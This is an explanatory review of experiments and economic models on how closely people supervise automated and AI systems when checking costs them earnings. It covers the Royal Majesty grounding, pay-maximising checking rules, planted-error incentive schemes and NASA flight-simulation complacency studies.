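# Experiments on How People Trade Safety Against Pay When Supervising Automated Systems

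## What these experiments study and how they are built

A person supervising an automated system that usually works has to decide how closely to watch it. Watching takes time away from work that pays, such as producing more or finishing a second task, but if the system fails while the person is looking elsewhere, the failure may go uncaught. For more than three decades, researchers have run experiments that recreate this choice to measure how much people check the system and how that changes with pay. Most of the early work comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Economists, management scholars and computer scientists joined later.

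The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a real case of supervision failing. On 10 June 1995 the ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the cable to the GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from speed and heading and ignoring wind and current. The only signs were one second of chirping and two small abbreviations on a display in the chart room, and nobody noticed for more than 34 hours. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour,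 but they took the coordinates from the same receiver, so this could not expose the error. They did not regularly compare the GPS position with the one from Loran-C, a second navigation system, which showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The autopilot's maker had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing equipment that works faultlessly. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, along with poor training, flaws in the bridge system's design and the second officer's failure to act on several warning signs.

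Money plays little part in that account. The NTSB attributed the missing checks to trust in a receiver that had worked for three and a half years, an awkward bridge layout and lax routine. An officer needed only a short walk to compare the two receivers. In an experiment, researchers can set a price for checking and vary it.

### Supervision and three ways it falls short

Supervision means watching or checking an automated system to catch and correct its failures. Researchers also call it monitoring, oversight or verification. A check is a single act of inspection, such as glancing at a gauge or testing a piece of code, and it takes time, effort or money. The opportunity cost of a check is what the person gives up by making it, such as earnings from another task.

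Two percentages recur in the results. Reliability is the share of cases the system handles correctly. The detection rate is the share of its failures that the supervisor notices. A system with 99% reliability fails in ten of a thousand cases, and a supervisor who notices five of those failures has a detection rate of 50%.

In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) found that most definitions of complacency share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some optimal or normal rate, and performs worse as a result. Researchers still dispute whether complacency must include worse performance, such as missing failures or noticing them late.

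Automation bias means using an automated recommendation in place of one's own search for information. It produces errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong prompt. Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong and the person could have done better. Someone who accepts a wrong answer they could not have improved on has not overrelied. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in nearly this sense, for following AI advice where independent judgement would have led to a better outcome.

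Complacency concerns how much a person looks, automation bias concerns where the person's information comes from, and overreliance concerns the final decision. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* showed all three. They were complacent when they read coordinates off the GPS display without taking in the abbreviations that marked them as unreliable. The chief officer showed automation bias when he took a radar target for the buoy he was expecting because the electronic map agreed, and never confirmed it by eye. The second officer showed overreliance when he kept trusting the displayed position after lookouts had reported lights that did not belong there, although he had a working Loran-C at hand.

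The three can also occur separately. A programmer who reads every line of code written by an AI system but approves a bug they could have spotted has over-relied on the system, though not by checking too little. The causes of the three still overlap. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias both depend heavily on where people direct their attention.

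### The five parts of a design

Any experiment on this choice has five parts: an automated system that sometimes fails, a competing activity, a payment rule, a measure of supervision, and a standard for what counts as too little supervision.

The researcher has to know when the automated system is wrong, which is often impossible in a real workplace. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied recruiters who received AI recommendations about job candidates. He built the applications from survey data that included each person's measured math ability and asked the recruiters to judge only that ability, so every recommendation could be checked against a known answer.

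Failures also differ in how visible they are. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave programmers a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. Some of its solutions were correct, some had a defect that made the automatic tests fail, and some had a defect that passed those tests. Only the hidden defects show whether people check without being prompted. In a few experiments the system never fails. Wahn and Schmitz (2024), in *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm*, studied offloading, or handing part or all of a task to an automated system, using a computer that was always right. Such an experiment can measure how willing people are to hand over a task, but not how often they detect failures.

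The competing activity gives the person a reason to look away. It may be a separate task, more items of the same work, or just rest, since most people value saving effort. Leaving it out can change an experiment's results. Parasuraman and Manzey's review associates complacency with situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which the system's reliability no longer affected complacency when people had only that system to watch.

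Payment rules come in a few basic forms. A flat fee is the same whatever participants do, so they earn no less if they miss a failure or neglect a second task. Any checking they do under a flat fee comes from other motives, such as conscientiousness, curiosity or a wish to do what the experimenter seems to expect. A piece rate is a fixed amount for each unit of work. In the standard version of their experiment, Holstein and colleagues paid 6 pence for each image that a participant classified correctly with AI advice. A bonus is an extra payment for meeting a condition, and a deduction takes money away. Some designs add an audit, an inspection of the participant's own conduct with consequences for pay.

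Researchers have no single accepted measure of supervision. Some count checks, as Dell'Acqua did by recording which information recruiters opened in each application and how long they spent on it. Others track eye movements, or measure detection rates and response times. A count of checks leaves out their quality, and a detection rate depends on both willingness to look and skill at recognising faults. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore kept three measures separate: how thorough and confident people said they were, what they visibly did to examine the code, and whether they fixed the defect. Questionnaires about hypothetical situations are less direct evidence of behaviour. Merritt and colleagues used one to ask 475 online respondents how often they would monitor various systems, and acknowledged that recording actual monitoring, for instance by eye tracking, would give stronger evidence.

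Finally, to judge whether participants checked too little, researchers need a standard for how much checking is enough. If a machine fails once in ten thousand cases and each failure costs a cent, a sensible person will hardly check it. The standard can be a written rule that participants are supposed to follow, or the performance of people who do the same task by hand. It can also be the pay-maximising benchmark, the amount of checking that would earn a participant the most money on average. Researchers can calculate this benchmark only if checks and missed failures both have known prices. Many studies have no such standard and compare two groups with each other, so they can show that one group checked less but not whether either group checked too little.

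### Terms for reading the results

Random assignment means that chance decides which participant gets which version of the experiment. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned 181 professional recruiters to a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none. Experienced and careful recruiters should then be spread about evenly over the four groups, so a difference in accuracy can be attributed to the AI. Comparisons without random assignment are weaker. Wahn and Schmitz estimated the effect of merely having a second task by comparing their participants with those from their earlier study, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

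In a between-group comparison, each participant sees only one version. Holstein and colleagues, for example, divided 180 people among three payment rules. In a within-person comparison, each participant sees several versions. Dissanayake and colleagues gave each of 36 programmers six tasks, two with correct code, two with a visible failure and two with a hidden defect. This design keeps stable differences in skill from affecting the comparison, so it needs fewer people, but participants learn as they go, and seeing one version can affect how they respond to the next. Researchers usually address this by varying the order from person to person, as Dissanayake and colleagues did.

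The effect size *d* expresses a difference in a common unit. For two groups it is

*d* = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how widely individuals within the groups differ. For comparisons within persons, researchers often divide by the standard deviation of each person's change instead. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At *d* = 0.8 the average member of the higher group scores above roughly 79% of the lower group, if scores follow a bell curve.

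Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Wahn and Schmitz had 26 people in each experiment, which they calculated gave them 80% power to detect a difference of *d* = 0.80 between two experiments. Their power to detect a medium difference of *d* = 0.5 was only about 42%, so a study of that size would miss a real medium-sized effect more often than it found it. A null result from small groups is therefore weak evidence that pay or reliability makes no difference.

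Dell'Acqua preregistered his experiment, which means he filed the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting the data. Preregistration makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the one that gave the desired result.

### Seven designs compared

The designs differ mainly in whether the competing activity is paid and whether participants are penalized for missing a failure. An experiment needs both the pay and the penalty to give participants a direct choice between supervising and earning. If the competing activity is unpaid, checking takes only effort. A participant who wants money also has no reason to check unless misses are penalized.

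| Design | Does the competing activity pay? | Does a missed failure cost the participant money? |
|---|---|---|
| Watching an automated gauge while doing other tasks | Usually not | Usually not |
| Checks and alarm responses compared with a known optimum | Varies between experiments | Usually, in points or money |
| Handing a task to a computer to earn a bonus elsewhere (Wahn and Schmitz) | Yes, 10 cents per solved puzzle in two of three experiments | Yes, in the same two: no bonus and €5 off the base pay if joint accuracy fell below 90% |
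| Breaking a safety rule in a simulated plant | Yes, through pay for output | Indirectly, where an audit can reduce pay for breaking the rule |
| Recruiters using AI of different quality (Dell'Acqua) | No, skipping checks saves only effort | Yes, through incentives for accuracy |
| Changing what people are paid for when they check AI output (Holstein and colleagues) | No separate task, but a five-minute limit makes time scarce | Yes, the reward for that item |
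| Supervising an AI agent that writes code (Dissanayake and colleagues) | No | No, participants received compensation for their time |

The paid bonus-task experiments and the simulated plant attach money to both sides of the trade-off, but both differ from ordinary supervision. Wahn and Schmitz threatened a deduction, but their computer made no mistakes, so participants who handed over the whole task could not lose the €5. In one of the two paid experiments, participants had been told this. In the plant, the participant breaks a safety rule to raise output, which is closely related to failing to check a machine but is a different act.

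## How much checking would maximise pay

Once checks and missed failures both have a price, the pay-maximising benchmark is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a participant handles items one at a time and can either accept the system's output or check it first. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, *L* the money the participant loses by letting an error through, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the participant expects to lose *p* × *L* on the item. With a check, the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, because only errors that slip past the check cost anything, but the participant also pays *c*. So the check is worth making when

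*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

A participant who could earn 10 cents a minute on another task loses 1 cent by spending 6 seconds on a check. If a miss costs 50 cents and a check catches 90% of errors, checking pays only when the failure rate *p* is above 1/(0.9 × 50), or about 2.2%. Each check avoids an average of 2.25 cents in penalties if the system fails in 5% of cases, but only 0.45 cents if it fails in 1%. At the 1% rate, a participant who checks all of 1,000 items gives up $10 of other earnings to avoid $4.50 in penalties. One who checks nothing has a detection rate of zero but ends up $5.50 better off.

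Checking raises expected pay only if the penalty for a miss exceeds about $1.11 at a failure rate of 1%, or about $11.11 at 0.1%.

If all items look alike, pay is highest when the supervisor checks either every item or none. In practice, some items usually look riskier than others. Suppose the system fails in 1% of cases overall, but all the failures fall within a recognisable tenth of the items. In that tenth, *p* is 10% and a check saves 4.5 cents, so the best policy is to check only those items.

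The rule also assumes that the participant cares only about average earnings and knows *p*. Someone who dreads a large deduction will sensibly check more. People also act on the failure rate they believe in, which may be wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers' misperceptions of an AI system's capability affect the effort they put in. Early checks teach the participant how reliable the system is, so it can make sense to check the first twenty items at a loss and then stop. A benchmark calculated from the true *p* is therefore a harsh standard for participants who had to find out *p* for themselves.

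### When someone else bears the loss

*L* covers only what the participant loses. If a miss also hurts other people, the benchmark for society should use the total harm, *S*, instead, and a check is worth making when *p* × *d* × *S* > *c*. With a failure rate of 0.1% and a 50-cent penalty, a check that takes 1 cent of time saves the participant about a twentieth of a cent, so a participant who wants to maximise pay will skip it. If each miss costs strangers $100, the same check prevents 9 cents of harm on average, so that participant is checking far too little from everyone else's point of view.

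A check can cost far less than the failure it would prevent. The *Royal Majesty* accident caused a $7 million loss. If comparing the ship's two receivers had taken a dollar's worth of an officer's time and been certain to expose the fault, it would have been worth doing at any chance of failure above one in seven million.

Making the supervisor pay for the whole harm would close the gap, but few workers could afford it. Economists treat this as a liability problem. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a manufacturer that chooses an AI system's accuracy and price, and a user who decides whether to buy it and how hard to investigate independently. Using the system's prediction may harm third parties, and the paper looks for the best way to split liability between the manufacturer and the user. Moving liability to the user gives the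 user more reason to check. It also gives the manufacturer less direct reason to make the system accurate, although a user who bears the losses should be willing to pay more for accuracy.

In most laboratory tasks, a missed failure harms nobody outside the laboratory, so these experiments can show whether people check as much as their own pay warrants, but not whether they would check enough to protect a ship's passengers.

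### How often to look at a system that runs continuously

Gauges and autopilots don't deliver items one by one, so the supervisor has to decide how long to wait between looks. Suppose failures are rare, occurring λ times a minute on average, and last until someone notices. Each minute of an unnoticed failure costs *h*, and each look costs *c* and always reveals a failure. Looking every *T* minutes costs *c*/*T* per minute. A failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes on average, which adds λ*hT*/2 per minute. The total is smallest at

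*T* = √(2*c* / λ*h*).

With one failure per 100 minutes, a loss of 2 cents for each unnoticed minute and a cost of 1 cent per check, checking every 10 minutes maximises pay. If failures become a hundred times rarer, the best interval grows to 100 minutes. Greater reliability here makes checks less frequent but never pointless, because an unnoticed failure would go on costing money indefinitely.

Research on this question began with a theory that left out payoffs. In the 1960s the psychologist John Senders borrowed a theorem from signal processing, which says that to reconstruct a signal whose highest frequency is *W* cycles per second, one must sample it at least 2*W* times per second. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how he tested it. Five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer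 crossed a threshold. They looked more often at the faster dials, by about 2.4 extra glances per second for each extra cycle per second, close to the predicted 2. When Senders later gave six dials to five high-school students, the figure was only 0.61. These students looked at the slow dials more often than the theorem requires and at the fast ones less often.

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and got similar results. They also found that people didn't look on a fixed schedule, but were more or less likely to glance at a dial depending on its pointer's angle and speed. This is sensible, since a pointer last seen near its limit is worth checking again soon.

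In these experiments every dial mattered equally, and the only drawback of looking at one was losing the chance to look at another. Other researchers added gains and losses to their models. In Carbonell's model, a person divides attention among several instruments, and the risk for each is the loss if it crosses a limit multiplied by the probability that it will. That probability grows with the time since the last look, and the best strategy is always to look at the instrument with the highest risk. In 1970 the engineer Thomas Sheridan worked out how long a supervisor should wait between samples to get the highest payoff, assuming that the supervisor resets the controls after each one.

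*Supervisory sampling and control* describes an early experiment in which participants predicted a randomly varying signal and chose when to sample it. Their results depended on a penalty for sampling plus the square of their errors, and they departed from the optimal strategy in several consistent ways. This is fairly close to a choice between supervising and earning, except that the participants were tracking a signal themselves, not supervising an automated system. Eisma and colleagues also describe three experiments by Fleetwood, with five people in each, in which participants earned points for detections and had to wait before they could view a new dial. Both the points and the delay affected how long people looked at each dial. So there is some evidence that what people lose by looking affects how they look, but it comes from very few people.

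### Do missed failures show complacency?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used this theory in 2000 to criticise how researchers identified complacency. A person with several things to watch can't watch them all at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures, and misses alone don't prove complacency. To infer it, a researcher has to work out how often an optimal observer would sample the automated system and then show that the person sampled it less often. The participant in the first example who checked nothing at a 1% failure rate missed every failure but was not complacent when judged by pay.

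*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) presents a model of optimal sampling for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated, and applies it to previously published results. People who had worked with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the others. But they became more efficient with time, which Bagheri and Jamieson argued was inconsistent with complacency as the cause of the poor monitoring.

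In their model, the best sampling strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which conflicts with the checking rule above. The two can be reconciled if the model's standard is to catch every failure within a fixed time. To catch a warning that stays on for ten seconds, an operator must look at least every ten seconds, however rarely it comes on. If the standard is pay, rarer failures justify fewer looks. Researchers using different standards could therefore disagree about who was complacent, even with the same eye-movement data.

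Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel raised a broader objection in their 2004 article *Human factors and folk models*, which uses complacency as its main example of a "folk model", an everyday notion that passes for a scientific one. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could refute these models, and that people stretch them to cover situations they were never meant for. They wanted the field to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance.

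Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, repeated John Flach's complaint that explanations based on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them, can be circular. They say the operator lost awareness because of complacency, but the evidence of complacency is that the operator lost awareness. Dekker was also angry about the consequences, and described a prosecutor who had accused an operator of criminal negligence for having "lost situation awareness" in an accident that killed two people. He argued that terms that sound neutral in a laboratory help courts and investigators blame individuals for what may be faults in the equipment.

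Parasuraman and two co-authors had already answered the folk-model charge by pointing to a large body of experiments and arguing that researchers can tie the disputed concepts to definite measurements. But they were defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, so their reply supports the concept of complacency only by analogy. Parasuraman and Manzey's attention-based account does address complacency, and it is more specific than calling someone careless. Dekker still cited their review as an example of the circular reasoning he was criticising.

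Moray and Inagaki's point still holds. It also limits what a comparison with manual work can show, because an optimal observer would often look less at a gauge that a machine controls than at one they control by hand. But Dekker went too far when he cited their article as proof that complacency is "nonsense", because they set a condition for finding complacency that a researcher can meet.

The charge of circularity is fair when an investigator infers complacency from an accident and then uses it to explain the accident. It doesn't apply to an experiment that counts checks separately from misses and compares them with a number fixed in advance, because the participants might have reached that number. Such an experiment still can't show why someone checked too little. They may be tired, overestimate the system, or care about something the payment scheme leaves out. "Complacency" here describes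 a shortfall in checking but doesn't explain it. Dekker and Hollnagel asked for measures of performance in place of guesses about the mind, and a count of checks against a stated standard comes close to that.

### Why checking a reliable system is expensive to buy

So far the penalty has been treated as fixed, but an employer has to choose it, and under the checking rule it must be large when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a worker who can skip a one-cent check unobserved needs more than $11.11 at stake on each item to make checking worthwhile. Few workers would accept a job in which one mistake costs a hundred times what they earn in a minute. The employer can instead offer a reward for every correct item, but the reward has to be just as large, and because nearly every item is correct anyway, the employer pays it nearly every time. Over 1,000 items, the employer would pay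 about $11,110 in rewards for checks that cost the worker $10 in total.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, it may lead firms to delay adopting the better system, let it run without oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. This may happen even where a person and an AI system together would produce the best results.

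In the example, suppose a miss costs the firm $1,000 and the system fails in 0.1% of cases. A check prevents 90 cents of loss on average and takes a cent's worth of time, so the firm would want it. But if the reward comes on top of the ordinary wage, the firm would spend $11.11 to save 90 cents, so it does better without the check. Rewards of this kind become worthwhile only when a miss costs more than about $12,300, or about $123 if the failure rate is 1%.

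In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) had reached the related conclusion that an organisation that wants effort from its human decision-makers may invest less in making its AI reliable. Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters' effort rests on similar reasoning. A more hopeful suggestion in the Wharton summary is to build systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people can concentrate their checks where *p* is high, as in the earlier example of the recognisable tenth.

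Could a cleverer payment rule avoid the problem? Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that no rule based only on the accuracy of the finished work can avoid it entirely. In their model a worker chooses an effort level *e*, which gives a probability *q*(*e*) of catching an error when there is one. The finished item is correct with probability

1 − *p* × (1 − *q*(*e*)).

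Effort affects the number of correct items only through a term multiplied by *p*, so careful and careless workers produce almost identical records when *p* is small. If pay rises in proportion to that number, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p* as *p* shrinks. Checking a random sample of the work doesn't help, because errors are just as rare in the sample.

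For more complicated rules, such as a bonus for a perfect record, they proved a weaker bound. If workers care only about average earnings, the payment must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*. When the failure rate falls from 1% to one in a million, 1/*p* grows ten-thousandfold but its logarithm only triples. The payment still has no upper limit as *p* approaches zero, but a firm could afford to triple it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any rule keeps the payment that low, though, so how bad the paradox is in practice remains an open question.

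All of this assumes that the employer cannot see effort. An experimenter who records every check could pay participants a cent for each one, but they might then click without looking.

### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors on purpose. A small share of items, which they call sentinel tasks, carry a wrong AI output that the employer already knows to be wrong. The worker knows how often this happens but not which items are affected, and earns a bonus for each planted error they correct. If the share is ρ and the bonus is *b*, checking pays when

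ρ × *d* × *b* > *c*.

The bonus needed to make checking worthwhile does not depend on how often the system itself fails. If the employer plants errors in 5% of items, and a check still costs 1 cent and catches 90% of errors, the bonus for each planted error corrected has to be just over 22 cents. A worker who checks all 1,000 items corrects about 45 of the 50 planted errors and earns about $10 in bonuses, roughly what the checking cost. The table compares this bonus with a reward for every correct item, using the smallest payments that make checking worthwhile.

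| System's own failure rate | Reward needed per correct item | Total rewards over 1,000 items | Total bonuses with errors planted in 5% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.22 | about $221 | about $10 |
| 1% | $1.11 | about $1,110 | about $10 |
| 0.1% | $11.11 | about $11,110 | about $10 |

The employer also has to pay for preparing the planted items, which produce no new work. More seriously, the scheme works only if planted errors resemble real ones. If they are cruder, workers can learn a quick check that catches planted errors but misses real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest altering correct outputs or reusing AI mistakes that people have already corrected. Reused mistakes are harder to spot because they are genuine, but the employer needs a stock of them.

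The researchers tested the scheme on two existing datasets, a survey of American voters and a collection of protein measurements, using labels that people check to estimate a statistic. For the same precision, their full method, which also chooses which items to send to people, cut the budget by about 80% on the survey and 70% on the protein data. But the workers were simulated. The researchers assumed a formula for the cost of effort and assumed that everyone maximises their pay, so the savings are what the scheme would achieve if people followed the checking rule.

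## Watching an automated gauge while doing other tasks

Experiments with real people began long before Yin and colleagues' simulations. One of the most often repeated uses the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simplified flight simulation from NASA, and does not penalize participants for checking or for missing a failure. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) used the battery in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* to produce what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance.

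### Three tasks on one screen

The participant sits at a computer with a joystick and a keyboard, and three tasks run at once in separate windows. In the tracking task, the participant uses the joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre. In the fuel task, two main tanks drain at 800 gallons a minute. The participant has to keep each of them near 2,500 gallons by switching pumps on and off to bring in fuel from other tanks.

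The computer handles the third task, watching four engine gauges. Each pointer normally wobbles around the middle of its scale. Sixteen times every ten minutes, at irregular intervals, one pointer shifts away from the middle, which counts as a malfunction. If the automation detects this, a red light comes on and the computer corrects the fault within four seconds. If it doesn't, a green "OK" light stays on and the participant has ten seconds to press the key for that gauge before it resets itself. A missed failure therefore does no further damage in the simulation. The original version gave feedback only for correct responses, so people who missed most of the failures had little chance of finding out. In a newer version of the battery, which 72 students used in *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026), a red border appears after a late or missed response.

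Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had already described the first of the 1993 paper's two experiments in detail. Twenty-four adults practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, giving each equal attention. The experimenters then told them to concentrate on tracking and fuel because the computer would take over the gauges, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

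Reliability here means the share of malfunctions that the automation detected. For some participants it stayed at 87.5% (14 out of 16), and for others at 56.25% (9 out of 16). Parasuraman and Manzey's later review gives the lower figure as 52%. For the rest, reliability switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions. In the last 20 minutes of the fourth, the experimenters turned the automation off to imitate a complete breakdown.

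### Constant and variable reliability

According to the review, participants whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures on average, compared with 82% for those whose automation varied in reliability. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. When the automation broke down completely, the constant-reliability group improved but did not reach the other group's level.

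The researchers had predicted that the groups would diverge in this way. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", which means forming an attitude to something when you first encounter it and not reconsidering it later. People have reason to reconsider their attitude to automation that works well for ten minutes and poorly for the next ten, but not to automation that always behaves the same way. The detection rates fit this account, but they don't measure what participants believed about the automation.

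More surprisingly, the level of constant reliability made no significant difference. People who had to catch seven failures every ten minutes did about as badly as people who had to catch two, although someone weighing the benefits of looking should watch the less reliable system more closely. This null result is weak evidence because only 24 participants were spread over four schedules. Merritt and colleagues cite a later experiment in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower, but still fewer than when they monitored by hand.

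The table uses the detection rates to estimate how well the person and machine did together. The figures are approximate because the 33% average is applied to both constant schedules.

| Reliability schedule | Malfunctions the automation caught | Share of the rest that participants caught | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 87.5% | 33% | about 92% |
| Constant, low | 56.25% | 33% | about 71% |
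| Alternating | 72% on average | 82% | about 95% |

On these figures, people with the alternating system did slightly better overall than people with the constantly good one, even though the alternating system missed more than twice as many malfunctions. This resembles Bastani and Cachon's suggestion that a firm might choose a less reliable system to keep its workers engaged. But low reliability alone did not keep people engaged here, as the second row shows.

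### Did attention move to the other tasks?

In the second experiment of the 1993 paper, participants had only the gauges to watch. They detected nearly all the failures, and the automation's reliability no longer affected how many they caught. So people can see these failures and know what to do about them. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that people miss failures when other tasks compete for their attention, because those who trust the automation attend to the tasks they still have to do manually.

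A separate experiment in the 1992 report provides some support for this. The computer took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time, and participants tracked the circle more accurately when the computer was handling the gauges or the fuel. Relieving people of one task can therefore improve their work on another, though the benefit shrank with practice.

Other results in the same report fit less well with the idea that the constant-reliability group neglected the gauges in order to fly better. That group should then have had better tracking and fuel scores than the variable-reliability group, but it did not. Parasuraman and colleagues took this to mean that the variable-reliability group caught more failures without taking attention away from the manual tasks. Small differences could have gone unnoticed in a group of 24, especially in the fuel scores, which had varied enormously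 between people in the separate experiment. But the people who missed failures may have gained nothing measurable in return. Their minds may have wandered, or they may have saved themselves some effort.

Participants may also have missed failures partly because they had just been told to concentrate on tracking and fuel. These instructions may have lowered detection in both groups, but they cannot explain why constant reliability was worse than variable reliability, since everyone heard them. In *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, Prinzel (2002) told 30 people to attend to all three tasks equally, and they still monitored less well when reliability was constant than when it varied.

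The difference was smaller than in the original study, however. Prinzel used a score that averages the detection rate with the share of false alarms avoided, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. The mean scores were 0.77 with constant reliability and 0.86 with variable reliability. If participants raised hardly any false alarms, those scores correspond to detection rates of about 54% and 71%, a gap of 17 percentage points compared with 49 in the original. Prinzel's participants also differed in other ways. All had taken part in earlier monitoring experiments, and most were learning to fly.

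### An earlier null result and rarer failures

Not every experiment found complacency. In 1989 Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone gave people a two-hour simulated air traffic control task, with or without an automated aid that warned of possible collisions. The aid failed twice, once early and once late. People who used it were slower to respond to the first failure but faster to respond to the second, whereas growing complacency should have made them slower.

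Prinzel writes that Parasuraman and colleagues offered two explanations: the session was too short, and participants had only one thing to do. The first is hard to accept because complacency appeared in their own experiment after about 20 minutes. The second is much stronger because their participants also monitored well when they had only the gauges to watch.

Another worry is that the battery's automation fails far more often than any system an airline would install. Even the better version missed a malfunction every five minutes. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman addressed this by having the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, people were worse at catching that failure when they also had manual tasks to do, and when it came late in the session rather than early, so complacency in the battery doesn't depend on frequent failures.

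*Near-Perfect Automation*, a more recent study with a different task, supports the same conclusion. In it, 73 people spent 40 minutes monitoring three automated search feeds that made only two mistakes in total. Only 34% of participants caught the miss, where the system overlooked something it should have reported, while 67% caught the false alarm, where it reported something that wasn't there. Each failure gives only one yes-or-no result per person, so a study with so few failures needs many more people than the original experiment, which recorded dozens of failures for some participants.

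In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people watched three automated displays and overlooked misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms. False alarms are probably easier to catch because the system draws attention to them, while a miss produces no signal. Every automation failure in the original battery is a miss, so its low detection rates may understate how well people supervise automation in general. They may still be a fair measure for machines that fail silently, or almost silently, like the GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty*.

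### Where people looked

Eye trackers can help distinguish people who failed to look from people who looked but failed to notice. Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the battery experiment with an eye tracker, and other researchers used the same method in related tasks. According to Merritt and colleagues' summary of the results, operators who missed automation failures looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Eye movements are better evidence that attention moved than the tracking and fuel scores are, because they show where operators looked. They don't prove that the operators looked too little, which depends on how often an optimal observer would have looked.

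In the original layout, the gauges were at the edge of the screen, away from the main manual task. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved them to the centre, where participants were already looking. Prinzel reports that participants still monitored poorly when the automation's reliability was constant at 87.5%, but not when it varied.

Jacqueline Duley and colleagues went further and superimposed the gauges on the tracking task, so participants following the circle had the gauges in view almost all the time. They still missed failures. People can look at a display without checking it, so a measure of supervision based on looking time can overstate how much checking takes place. Someone who seldom looks, though, is certainly not checking much.

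Gaze can also show whether people distribute their attention sensibly. The three displays in the 2019 study were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. If they handled equal numbers of events, the least reliable display failed six times as often as the most reliable, and people would have caught more failures by watching it more. But they looked at all three about equally, and their detection rates hardly changed with reliability. They also missed more failures when the workload was high. An equal split would make sense for someone who had not worked out which display was least reliable, so people may have known too little about the failure rates rather than been indifferent to them.

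### Experience, confidence and alertness

Most participants in these experiments were students or other people without a pilot's licence, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency in experts as well as novices. Metzger and Parasuraman, for example, tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid missed a conflict, the controllers were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the aid.

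The review also concluded that practice alone does not eliminate complacency. The original experiment suggests this too, because participants whose imperfect automation had constant reliability used it for 100 minutes and their detection rate stayed low. However, they did not learn about their misses, and practice with that information might work better. Merritt and colleagues also cite evidence that complacency is more likely when nobody explains why an automated aid behaves as it does.

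People differ in how well they monitor. Prinzel divided participants by self-efficacy, their confidence that they could do a monitoring task well. The confident and unconfident groups had performed equally well on an earlier test. In the experiment, only the unconfident people whose automation had constant reliability did significantly worse than the rest. When the work became harder, participants could hand the tracking task to the computer. None of the confident people did so, but 87% of the unconfident people did, and the unconfident group then monitored the gauges better.

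That last result is unusual in this line of research because participants could give up some of their other work to make time for supervision. But they lost nothing by giving up the tracking task, and an employee who had to sacrifice paid output might choose differently. Prinzel also didn't assign people to be confident or to use the computer's help, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

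### Questionnaires for complacency potential

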